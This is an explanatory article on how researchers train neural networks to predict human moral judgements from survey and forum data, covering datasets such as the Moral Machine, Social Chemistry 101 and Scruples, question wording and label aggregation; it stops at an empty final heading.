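# Learning moral judgements from human survey data with neural networks

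## What it means to learn moral judgements from answers

Machine learning researchers teach a neural network moral judgements by asking many people what they think of described acts or choices, then training the network on the answers so that it predicts how people would judge cases outside the survey. This work belongs to machine ethics, which *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) defines as the study of how to design and implement ethical decision-making in computers, robots and other automated machines. Its methods come from moral psychology, where experimenters ask participants to judge people's conduct in short hypothetical stories. Crowdsourcing, the practice of paying large numbers of people online for small tasks, makes the scale of these surveys possible.

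Software already screens job applications and drives cars, and the engineers who design it want to use models of moral judgement to predict which outcomes people will find unacceptable. Psychologists want a precise account of how people weigh moral considerations against each other, and a model that predicts moral judgements well may provide part of it.

### From a question to a prediction

A scenario is a described case that people judge. It can be a three-word phrase, a story of several paragraphs, or a choice between two groups whose ages and sizes the researcher has set. A respondent is anyone whose answer enters the data, whether a paid crowdworker or a forum member who votes on a stranger's dispute. A moral judgement is the respondent's verdict, such as "wrong", "acceptable" or "A is better than B". The label is the answer the model has to predict for a scenario. Researchers often compute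 it from several people's judgements, so it need not match any one respondent's judgement.

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a scenario encoded as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these in successive layers, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training sets the weights through many rounds of prediction and correction.

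In an invented example, five respondents judge whether "reading a friend's diary" is "wrong" or "acceptable". Four choose "wrong" and one chooses "acceptable". The researchers can label the scenario with the majority answer, "wrong", and discard the dissenting answer, or they can keep the label distribution, 80% "wrong" and 20% "acceptable".

Suppose researchers use the majority answer, "wrong", as the label, and early in training the network gives it a probability of 55%. A formula called the loss measures the gap between the output and the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the label, which here is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. An output of 90% would give a loss of 0.11, and an output of 10% would give 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights to keep the loss small across the whole dataset.

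The correction is easiest to follow in the simplest possible network, with one layer and one output:

change in weight = step size × (target − output) × input

The target is 1, because the label is "wrong". The input is the number the weight multiplies, for example 1 if the scenario involves private papers and 0 if it does not. The weight for private papers therefore rises by the step size times 0.45. The next time the network processes the diary scenario, its output for "wrong" is a little higher. Its output for "opening a flatmate's letters", a scenario no respondent has seen, also rises because it depends on the same weight. Sharing weights across scenarios in this way makes it possible to predict judgements beyond the survey. Larger networks work on the same principle, using calculus to divide the correction among the layers.

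The correction depends on which label is used. If the target is the distribution of answers, the correction is proportional to 0.80 − 0.55, or 0.25, and shrinks to zero as the output reaches 80%. A majority-answer target keeps pushing the output towards 100%, so a network trained on this example alone would become nearly certain about an act on which one in five respondents disagreed with the rest.

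*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this kind of learning. The dataset is a list of pairs (s, j), where s is a described situation and j is a judgement of it. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the sum of log p(j | s) over all the pairs, which is equivalent to lowering the total loss. Here p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to judgement j in situation s.

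For scenarios in ordinary prose, researchers usually start from a language model rather than from random weights. A language model is a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, typically by predicting missing or following words. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. The earlier training matters because many moral judgements depend on facts that the scenario leaves out. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, which nobody can judge without knowing that a live wire can give an electric shock.

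To test whether training has worked, researchers set aside some labelled scenarios and never use them for corrections. Held-out accuracy is the share of these scenarios on which the model's answer agrees with the label. If the model matches 850 of 1,000, its held-out accuracy is 85%. A network that had only stored its training examples would do badly on this test, so a high score is evidence that it has picked up some pattern. But the held-out labels come from the same dataset as the training labels, and so from the same sort of respondent. Talat and colleagues write that one could reasonably expect a good model to return roughly what a poll of the original population would, and no more. If the five respondents had come from a community where friends freely read each other's diaries, the label would probably have been "acceptable", and an accurate model would have predicted that.

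### Describing, steering and finding out what is right

Much of the argument about these models comes from switching between two senses of "morality". Barrett's encyclopedia entry *Morality* (2026) distinguishes a normative sense, what is actually good or bad, from a descriptive sense, what people judge to be good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* makes the same distinction. "Four out of five respondents condemned reading the diary" is a descriptive claim, which would be true even if reading the diary were innocent. "You should not read the diary" is a normative claim, because it is about whether the act is wrong rather than how many respondents condemned it.

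A model that outputs "wrong, 80%" for the diary could be used to describe what people think, to steer another system, or to find out what is right. These aims require different evidence, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

When the goal is to describe moral judgements, the test is whether a model's predictions match people's answers, and disagreement among respondents is part of the finding. Awad and colleagues give an example from medicine. In an emergency, hospital staff decide which patients get scarce beds and ventilators, and they may rely on considerations that appear in no written policy. A learning algorithm run on a record of their decisions could reveal those considerations, but its output would not show whether they are sound criteria or unfounded biases. Awad and colleagues leave that decision to ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public.

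In steering, another system uses the predictions to choose what it does. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States, then used it to choose among candidate sentences from a story-writing program. Besides accurate predictions, the designer needs a rule for turning predictions into actions, which the survey does not contain. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, ask whether knowing that 70% of annotators think an action right and 30% think it wrong tells us anything about how a machine should act. An office assistant program that comes across a colleague's diary might leave it closed whenever a majority would object, or whenever anyone would, or it might ask its user. The five respondents expressed no view on this because nobody asked them what a machine should do. Steering does not, however, require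 the labels to be morally correct. A company might want its product to avoid conduct that most customers find offensive, and accurate predictions of offence could serve that purpose whether or not those customers are right.

Finding out what is right requires more of the data than any other aim. Talat and colleagues argue that it is a category error to average moral opinions as though they were estimates, because morality has no single verifiable answer. They contrast this with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox, which anyone could check, and the mean of the guesses was very close to the true figure. They add that majorities in some parts of Europe hold hostile views of Roma people. A model trained on answers that express such views could learn the hostility without any loss of held-out accuracy.

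The comparison shows that moral surveys lack the check that made Galton's result convincing. Whether it shows more depends on what moral truth is, which is unsettled. Barrett describes one view, which goes back to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, that what is moral is whatever people agree on. If so, a good survey of a community would largely settle what is moral for that community. Some moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what people think, so even a unanimous community could be mistaken. Many philosophers take a position somewhere in between, using a method associated with John Rawls. They treat considered judgements as evidence, compare them with general principles, and revise whichever seems less secure. On that approach, the answers about the diary count as some evidence, although five quick clicks on a web form may not qualify as considered judgements.

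Talat and colleagues also deny that a model can be merely descriptive if it produces verdicts. They argue that a moral judgement is a prescription about how things ought to be, so a system that returns one for any input is prescribing, whatever its makers intended. Jiang and colleagues maintain that their model, Delphi, is descriptive. They released its training data as a record of particular participants' judgements, which they do not necessarily endorse, and they write that Delphi is not ready to be an authority for people's everyday ethical decisions.

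Much of this dispute is about how the output is worded. "Most respondents in this group would call it wrong" reports a prediction. Delphi's answers take the form "It's wrong", which makes the same prediction without mentioning the respondents, so a reader can't tell that it is based on a survey. Better wording would meet that part of the objection. It would not help when a machine acts directly on the output, because the prediction then operates as a rule of conduct however it is worded.

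### Learning from examples or starting from principles

Training on labelled scenarios is a bottom-up method because the system acquires its moral patterns from examples, whereas a top-down method starts from stated principles. Allen, Smit and Wallach popularised these terms in this field with *Artificial Morality* (2005), which also allowed for hybrids of the two. In a companion article, *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit describe the top-down approach as encoding a particular ethical theory in software so that the software can rank the available options.

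The survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes Jeremy, an early top-down program based on the utilitarian principle that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure. For each possible act, the user lists the people it would affect and estimates roughly how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel and how likely that is. The program adds up the figures and returns the act with the highest total. Anyone who disagrees with the result can check the sums and point out where they go wrong. A neural network doesn't give reasons that can be checked in this way, and Zhong and colleagues consider this opacity a danger of relying on learning alone.

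Moral principles are hard to apply to particular cases. Fraser and colleagues observe that a rule against killing would need endless exceptions, including ones for self-defence, spiders in the house and even the idiom "killing time". A rule against reading private papers would need exceptions for the parent of a missing teenager and for a historian in an archive. Principles can also conflict, as when a lie would protect a loved one's feelings. Allen and colleagues point out that some principles may be impossible to compute, because the consequences of an act have no obvious end.

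Jiang and colleagues also argue for working bottom-up because it reduces the role of the researchers' own values. The designer of a top-down system has to choose the principles, and a large collection of other people's verdicts makes that choice less necessary. The method does reduce the researchers' influence, but they concede that complete neutrality may be out of reach. Somebody still has to pick the scenarios, recruit the respondents and decide whether the label reflects the one dissenter about the diary. These decisions are harder to notice than a written principle, and so harder to dispute. Any prejudice the respondents share also goes into the training data.

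Bottom-up methods usually have descriptive aims and top-down methods normative ones, but there are exceptions. Zhong and colleagues class MedEthEx, an adviser for healthcare workers, as a hybrid. A biomedical ethicist trains it by supplying the most ethical course of action in sample cases, along with estimates of how strongly each option satisfies or violates duties such as respect for a patient's autonomy. The program then infers how the duties weigh against one another. It learns from examples, as a survey model does, but its examples are meant to show what one ought to do, and the duties come from an established theory. Zhong and colleagues also list ETHICS, a collection of test questions for language models, under both normative and descriptive evaluation, because its scenarios follow established ethical theories while its labels come from ordinary people.

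### From fixed dilemmas to general-purpose models

Early machine ethics relied heavily on logic and hand-written rules, but neural networks appeared in the field well before the large surveys. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2006 system by Guarini that classified cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. The Moral Machine website later gave researchers a new source of answers by putting dilemmas about self-driving cars to visitors from around the world. These were structured dilemmas, in which a fixed list of factors describes each option. The website's creators published their results in 2018, and other researchers used the answers that year to build models of individual and collective preference. Around 2020, attention moved to scenarios in everyday English. Several research groups released text datasets within a short time, including Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories,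 Scruples and ETHICS. ETHICS is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with reference answers for comparing models.

Delphi pooled much of this material. Its makers released it on 14 October 2021 as a paper and a public web page, and visitors began posting its mistakes almost at once. A later version of the paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), places the project among a growing number of studies of moral language, with logic programming as their forerunner. By the time the journal article appeared in 2025, general-purpose language models could answer the same questions without fine-tuning on survey data. Researchers have therefore built more benchmarks from human moral judgements, using the answers to test models that others have already trained.

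## Writing the scenarios and the question

The designers of a moral survey must decide how much to tell respondents about each case and what to ask them. Both decisions affect the answers, so a model trained on the answers will reproduce those effects along with the respondents' moral views.

### How much to tell respondents

One-line actions such as "reading a friend's diary" are the easiest scenarios to write and the quickest to judge, but respondents have to imagine the circumstances. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022), which describes a system for generating follow-up questions about a scenario, uses the example "lie to my friend". Most people would call that bad, but some would change their minds on learning that the lie protects a surprise party. Two respondents who disagree about the bare phrase may have pictured different lies. The problem is widespread, as the dataset in *What Makes it Ok to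 Set a Fire?* (2023) covers 115,000 actions, with added circumstances that change how acceptable they are.

The fixed list of factors in a structured dilemma removes much of this guesswork. Researchers can vary the factors independently and calculate how much each one changes the answers. But respondents can't raise considerations missing from the list, and the cases can be remote from ordinary life. *What would the average human do?*, a 2017 article in The Outline, reported the objection that dilemmas about self-driving cars are remote in this way, because a car that has lost control and must kill someone is extremely rare, while carmakers already face choices such as whether a car should drive more slowly to save fuel.

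A story of a few sentences can supply a motive, a setting and a relationship between the people in it. Somebody has to write each story, and the writer's choice of words may give away the intended verdict.

Forums provide long accounts that researchers don't have to pay anyone to write. The Scruples dataset draws on accounts from r/AmITheAsshole, a section of Reddit where people describe a dispute they were in and other members vote on who was at fault. These accounts contain details that researchers would be unlikely to invent, but the narrator is a party to the dispute and decides what to leave out. The accounts also differ from one another in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which fact decided a vote.

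### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known structured dilemmas come from the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it would kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each dilemma involved two groups of one to five characters and showed two outcomes side by side. In one outcome the car killed the first group and spared the second, and in the other it did the reverse. The 20 possible characters included a girl, an old man, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. The visitor answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on an outcome.

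The dilemmas varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or old
- female or male
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. A program generated one entirely at random and drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of the first six factors in the list. It set the last three factors at random in every dilemma. The randomisation makes the results interpretable. For example, young and old characters were equally likely to be crossing illegally, so a dislike of jaywalkers could not be mistaken for a preference about age.

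For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated the difference between the probabilities of sparing characters with one attribute and characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For age the difference was 0.49, so visitors spared the young in roughly three out of four dilemmas that set them against the old. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. The preference for the young conflicts with a German government commission's 2017 rules, which prohibit any distinction by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers who give children no special status should expect a backlash when a car kills a child, but they do not conclude that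 the commission was wrong.

An algorithm grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster is mostly Latin America, plus France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. The Southern cluster had especially strong preferences for sparing the young and for sparing women, and a weaker preference for humans over pets than the other clusters. Some of the variation correlated with social conditions. For instance, visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

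The respondents were people who chose to visit the site. Among those who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population by gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect for pedestrians versus passengers. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out such a site and people who don't. The dilemmas were also simpler than any real crash, because visitors knew for certain who each character was and who would die.

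### Did the forced choice hide a wish for equality?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick a group to kill. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this format made people appear to want discrimination that they would reject. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, asking about one factor at a time. Roughly half had to choose between two groups, and 87.7% of them chose to save women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did so for gender and about 80% for age.

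Bigman and Gray also argued that if the website had made visitors choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would infer that the public wants cars that discriminate by race.

Replying to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues pointed out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided on some other factor. If enough visitors had done so, the age effect would have vanished. They also objected that the two unequal options mentioned killing while the new option, "treat equally", did not, although the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second survey in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality remained high for gender, at 92.6%,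 but fell by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions. On legality, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were crossing lawfully.

The reply included unpublished data that bear more directly on the question. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for species, number, age or legality. The result for social status contradicted the visitors' own choices in the dilemmas, which had favoured executives over homeless people.

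The two methods disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both find that most people would have cars ignore gender, fitness and status when given that option, and both find support for saving more lives and for favouring lawful pedestrians. They differ mainly over age. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have drawn the final answer towards those choices, so the sliders are not a neutral test of that difference. Bigman and Gray were therefore right about several of the factors that most worried critics, and a model trained on the original clicks will learn preferences that many of the same people rejected a minute later.

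### Rules and stories from crowdworkers

Text datasets have no fixed list of factors to vary, so their designers need another way to cover a wide range of moral situations. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations that other people had already written. About 62,000 were titles of posts on r/AmITheAsshole and a Reddit forum for confessions. Another 30,000 came from a collection of everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby.

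For each situation, a crowdworker wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgement of it, and make sense without the situation. Workers were told to explain acceptable behaviour as they would to a five-year-old. The 137 workers who helped produce the 292,000 rules had passed a paid test and a review of their first attempts. For the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include "It is unacceptable to injure a person", "People should not steal from others" and "It is OK to want to take revenge".

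None of these rules judges the punch itself. A model trained on them can learn which norms a situation involves, but the rules do not settle which norm should prevail. They can also favour one side of a dispute. Forbes and colleagues told workers not to write a rule that merely inverted another, since that would add little information. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which used the Reddit portion, found that many situations had only a few rules, most of them supporting one side. Its researchers had to create rules for the other side by replacing judgement words with their opposites.

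In *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020) used the rules as writing prompts. They left out controversial ones and offered each crowdworker a choice of three. The worker then wrote a story around the chosen rule in a fixed seven-sentence format: the rule, a situation, a character's intention, a moral action, its consequence, an immoral action and its consequence. Both actions had to achieve the intention. After a round of checks, 12,000 of about 14,000 stories remained.

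In one story the rule is "You should be respectful of others at work", and James wants to eat lunch at his desk in an open-plan office. The moral action is to fetch a salad. The immoral action is to fetch a curry from an Indian takeaway, and the smell annoys his colleagues. The pairing is useful because the person, place and goal stay the same, so only the action can account for the difference in label. But the label comes from a worker who was asked to write an immoral action, not from a poll on eating curry at one's desk. Controversial rules were also left out, so a model trained on the stories will see few cases on which people are divided.

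Both datasets later went into the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data.

### Choosing an answer format

A forced choice is quick to make and produces a clear label. But it doesn't let respondents express indifference or reject both options, as became clear in the argument over the Moral Machine. It also gives a respondent who barely prefers one option the same weight as one who is certain.

Scales record how strongly people approve or disapprove. Annotators for Social Chemistry 101 rated actions on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", and a respondent could rate reading a friend's diary on the same scale. But people use scales differently, and one person's "bad" may express as much disapproval as another's "very bad". A researcher who needs a verdict must also decide where on the scale acceptable conduct begins.

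In a ranking, respondents put several options in order. Someone who finds a friend's diary could return it unread, leave it where it is, read a page or read it all. Ranking these four options compares all six pairs at once, but it doesn't show how far apart the options are or which of them are wrong, since one option ranks first even if all four are wrong. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) used a variant that records distances, in which participants listed the morally relevant facts in a scenario and divided 100 points among them.

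Free text lets respondents raise considerations that the designer never thought of, but researchers must then turn the answers into labels. Forbes and colleagues needed a second round of annotation, in which workers separated each rule's action from its judgement and filled in up to 12 categories, such as legality and cultural pressure. They collected 365,000 of these breakdowns, more than the number of rules.

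### How the question changes the data

Suppose that the five respondents in the diary example answer three versions of the question. Four answer yes to "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary?" All five answer yes to "Would most people say it is wrong?", because even the dissenter knows that his view is unusual. The dissenter and two of the people who called it wrong answer yes to "Would you read it?" The share of yes labels is therefore 80%, 100% or 60%, depending on the question, although nobody has changed their mind. A model trained on the majority answer to the third question would learn to predict that people would read the diary.

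Real respondents also answer these questions differently. Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to harm one person to benefit several. The students answered both "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?" for each dilemma. The average probability of a yes was 0.43 for acceptability and 0.51 for personal choice, so some students said they would do what they had just called unacceptable. When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, a yes was more likely for acceptability (0.38) than for personal choice (0.30). On practical dilemmas without moral content, the two questions produced the same result.

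The choice of question can also affect how much the answers depend on who gives them. In a study of 102 students, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

Neither question measures what people do. *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* describes an experiment in which participants came across a person in distress. Afterwards, 72% said helping had been the right thing to do, but 57% had not helped. At least 29% therefore said helping was right but had not helped.

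When a survey asks what most people think, respondents have to guess other people's opinions. For Social Chemistry 101, annotators recorded whether a rule's author had called an action good or bad, and then estimated what share of people would agree. This identifies unpopular rules without removing them from the dataset. But these estimates can be wrong in a consistent direction. According to research reviewed in *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*, people tend to overestimate how far their society accepts prejudice. A survey about the treatment of a minority could therefore produce more hostile labels if it asked what most people think than if it asked respondents for their own views.

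The Moral Machine's question, "What should the self-driving car do?", is different again because it is about a policy for machines. According to The Outline, earlier research by Iyad Rahwan, one of the website's creators, found that most people approve of cars that sacrifice their occupants to save others but would prefer not to ride in one. People's approval of these cars would mislead a manufacturer trying to predict sales, just as their reluctance to ride in one would mislead a regulator trying to gauge public approval.

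Smaller changes of wording have smaller effects. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong had online participants judge 15 scenarios using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the differences were so small that the researchers concluded that studies with different wordings are comparable. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) were less confident of this in *It's not right but it's permitted*. They asked 660 people to rate a minor wrong that would prevent a greater harm. Participants gave harsher ratings when asked whether the person "should" do it than when asked whether the act was "wrong". Telling participants that the act was illegal made every rating harsher and affected ratings of "impermissible" almost twice as much as the rest, although this difference appeared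 in only one of the two analyses.

Effects of this size matter little to a psychologist comparing averages, but they matter more to someone making majority labels, because a slight change in wording can reverse the label when respondents split 52 to 48.

### When the scenario points out what matters

Scenario writers choose which facts to include, and they tend to choose the ones that matter morally. A person who passes someone injured in the street has to notice the injury among other details, such as the light and the passers-by's clothes, but a person who reads "Ana walked past an injured man" is told about it. Kilov and colleagues call the ability to notice such facts moral sensitivity, and they count ETHICS and Scruples among the datasets that don't test for it.

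Kilov and colleagues tested what difference this makes. They first asked six language models and members of the public to list the morally relevant facts in 12 published scenarios and explain why they mattered. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of five questions, and four models were better at identifying the relevant facts. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and this time several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Some of the drop may instead be because the models had seen the published scenarios during training.

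A scenario's ending can also reveal its label. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to classify actions from Moral Stories as moral or immoral. Given only the action, the model was right 79% to 84% of the time, depending on how they chose the test stories. When the input also included the consequence, accuracy rose to 98% or 99%. The crowdworkers who wrote the stories had usually given moral actions happy endings and immoral ones unhappy endings, so the model could succeed by recognising a happy ending. A system choosing what to do can't use this cue, because the consequences have not happened yet.

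More recent models cope better with clutter. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,000 short cases, with and without additions such as irrelevant details, unrelated stories and old chat logs. The additions often changed how many morally relevant facts a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is good evidence that clutter no longer distracts such models easily. It is weaker evidence that they can find moral facts unaided, because the study compared each model's answers with its own answers to the same case without additions, and the researchers had favoured cases whose vocabulary most clearly signalled a moral issue. Thousands of verdicts on "reading a friend's diary" can teach a model that learns from survey labels that the act is wrong, but they give it no practice in recognising,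 from a description of someone tidying a shared flat, that the notebook in their hand is a diary.

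## Choosing respondents and turning answers into labels

Researchers choose whom to ask about each scenario and how to combine the answers into a label. These choices determine whose moral judgements a model learns and how high it can score.

### Who answers

Respondents are usually crowdworkers, because researchers can pay as many as they need to judge the same scenario. Researchers often screen them first. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 50 completed jobs to their study of choices between kidney patients, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*.

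Screening keeps out careless workers, but it can also exclude dissenters. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) vetted workers with a program that estimates each worker's reliability from how much they agree with the others. A worker who often disagrees with the rest about the colour of a car is probably careless, but one who often disagrees about what friends owe each other may just hold an unusual view.

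Volunteers cost nothing and can number in the millions, but only people interested in the subject take part, which may be why the Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young and mostly male.

Forum voters choose which stories to comment on, so a different group judges each one. They can also read earlier comments before they vote. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the original post, partly to make the votes more independent, but earlier comments could still influence voters. In their data from r/AmITheAsshole, voters blamed the other party in 54.4% of votes and the storyteller in 29.8%. It is unclear from the votes whether the storytellers had behaved better on average or had told their stories in their own favour.

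A survey company can recruit a representative panel, whose members match the population in age, sex, region and any other traits the company measures. The panel may still differ from the population in traits the company didn't measure, such as patience with long questionnaires. Long studies make this worse because people drop out. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics for five sessions of moral questions. Only 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

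A sample that represents one country well may be a poor guide to another. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how language models and people choose between patients, relies on human data mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") populations. The general public may also be the wrong group to ask. Boerstler and colleagues note that their participants, unlike doctors and patients, had no immediate stake in who received a kidney.

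### From several answers to one label

Suppose 70% of a population would call an act "wrong" and 30% would call it "acceptable", and researchers ask three people chosen at random.

The researchers could discard the scenario unless all three respondents agree, and ETHICS also filtered its scenarios by agreement. If each respondent has a 0.7 chance of answering "wrong", all three give that answer with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and all three answer "acceptable" with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. The scenario is therefore kept 37% of the time, and it then looks undisputed, although in about 7% of those cases its label is the minority's answer. Discarding suits a test of whether a model knows uncontroversial norms, but it removes many of the cases on which people would want guidance.

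If the researchers keep every scenario and take the majority answer, the label is "acceptable" whenever two or three of the respondents say so:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

If 70% of a population judges an action wrong and 30% judges it acceptable, the majority label from three randomly chosen people will contradict the population's majority 21.6% of the time. Asking five people reduces the risk to 16.3%, and asking eleven reduces it to 7.8%. Even a correct majority label doesn't record whether the majority was 51% or 99%.

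Keeping the label distribution preserves that information. Three answers can only give shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, never exactly 70%, but these errors average out over many similar scenarios, so a network trained on the shares would learn to output about 70%. If it were trained on the majority labels instead, it would learn to output about 78%, because that is how often the majority of three is "wrong".

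Researchers can also fit a separate model to each respondent, as Boerstler and colleagues did, or to each group of respondents. This treats dissent as a difference in views rather than an error in the label. Modelling individuals requires many answers per person, 60 per session in their study, and someone must still decide how to combine the models when one decision has to serve everyone. Modelling groups requires fewer answers from each member but assumes the members think alike.

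### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among respondents limits how well any model can score. The agreement ceiling is the best score a model could reach given the exact split of the population's answers on every scenario, but no information about who is answering.

In the example, a model that always answers "wrong" matches 70% of individual answers. A model that answers "wrong" with probability q, and gives the other verdict otherwise, matches on average a share of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is greatest when q is 1. For a whole dataset, the highest possible match rate is the average share of respondents who chose the most popular answer to each question.

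The loss has a limit of its own. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of q, 70% of answers incur a loss of −ln q and the other 30% incur −ln(1 − q). The average, known as the cross-entropy, is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when the forecast q equals the true share, 0.7, where the slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero. The loss there is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.611 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). An output of 50% gives 0.693, so a perfect forecast scores only slightly better than a coin toss. An output of 99% gives 1.39, even though it picks the same verdict as the perfect forecast.

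The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on how the labels were made. Suppose 70% of people would answer "wrong" for each scenario. A model that always answers "wrong" would then match 70% of individual answers, 78.4% of labels set by the majority of three respondents, and every label set by the majority of the whole population. A reported accuracy of 75% could therefore be impossible on one dataset and mediocre on another, even if both contain the same scenarios.

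### Scruples and its estimate of the best possible score

Lourie and colleagues built Scruples to study this kind of disagreement. Its Anecdotes section contains 32,766 stories from r/AmITheAsshole, with 626,714 votes on who was in the wrong: the author, the other party, everybody, nobody, or not enough information to tell. In one story, the author shuts the door on an insurance salesman before he can speak, and all seven voters blame the salesman. Its Dilemmas section contains 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the stories' titles. For each pair, five crowdworkers judged which action was less ethical. In one pair, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

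The median story has only eight votes, too few to show how the whole forum would divide. Lourie and colleagues therefore used a statistical method they call BEST to estimate the ceiling. They first fitted a Dirichlet distribution to describe how vote shares vary across stories. For each story, they combined this distribution with the story's own votes to get a range of plausible true shares. They then calculated the average score of a hypothetical oracle that knows the true shares. In simulations modelled on the Anecdotes, the estimated cross-entropy was within 0.1% of the oracle's actual score. With only three answers per scenario, the error was 1.1%.

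The table compares this estimate with scores for humans and for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that Lourie and colleagues fine-tuned on the votes. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and gives every possible answer equal weight, however rare. Lower cross-entropy is better.

| | Anecdotes, F1 | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
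| RoBERTa | 0.302 | 1.030 | 0.783 | 0.566 |
| Human | 0.490 | – | 0.804 | – |
| Estimated best | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.498 |

The human scores are below the best possible ones because people give their own views, while the oracle gives the most common view. Human performance is therefore too low a target for a model that predicts opinion.

RoBERTa came close to the ceiling on the Dilemmas but not on the Anecdotes. Always predicting the overall vote shares, regardless of the story, would give a cross-entropy of roughly 1.13 on the Anecdotes, so reading the stories helped the model only a little. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the model has more difficulty following a complicated narrative than making basic ethical judgements. That is plausible, but the two parts also differ in their respondents, their question and their number of possible answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate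 the effect of narrative complexity.

Training RoBERTa on each story's vote shares instead of its majority label reduced cross-entropy on the Anecdotes development set from 1.043 to 1.027 and raised F1 from 0.278 to 0.346. Treating each vote as a separate training example did not produce similar gains, probably because a few stories with thousands of votes dominated the training.

An output of 50% may mean that the model has learned that people are evenly divided, or that it can't predict their answers. To separate these possibilities, Lourie and colleagues had the network output a positive number for each answer instead of a single set of probabilities. Outputs of 7 and 3 predict a 70% share, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Outputs of 70 and 30 predict the same share with more confidence, and the standard deviation falls to under 5 points.

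### Low agreement on everyday dilemmas

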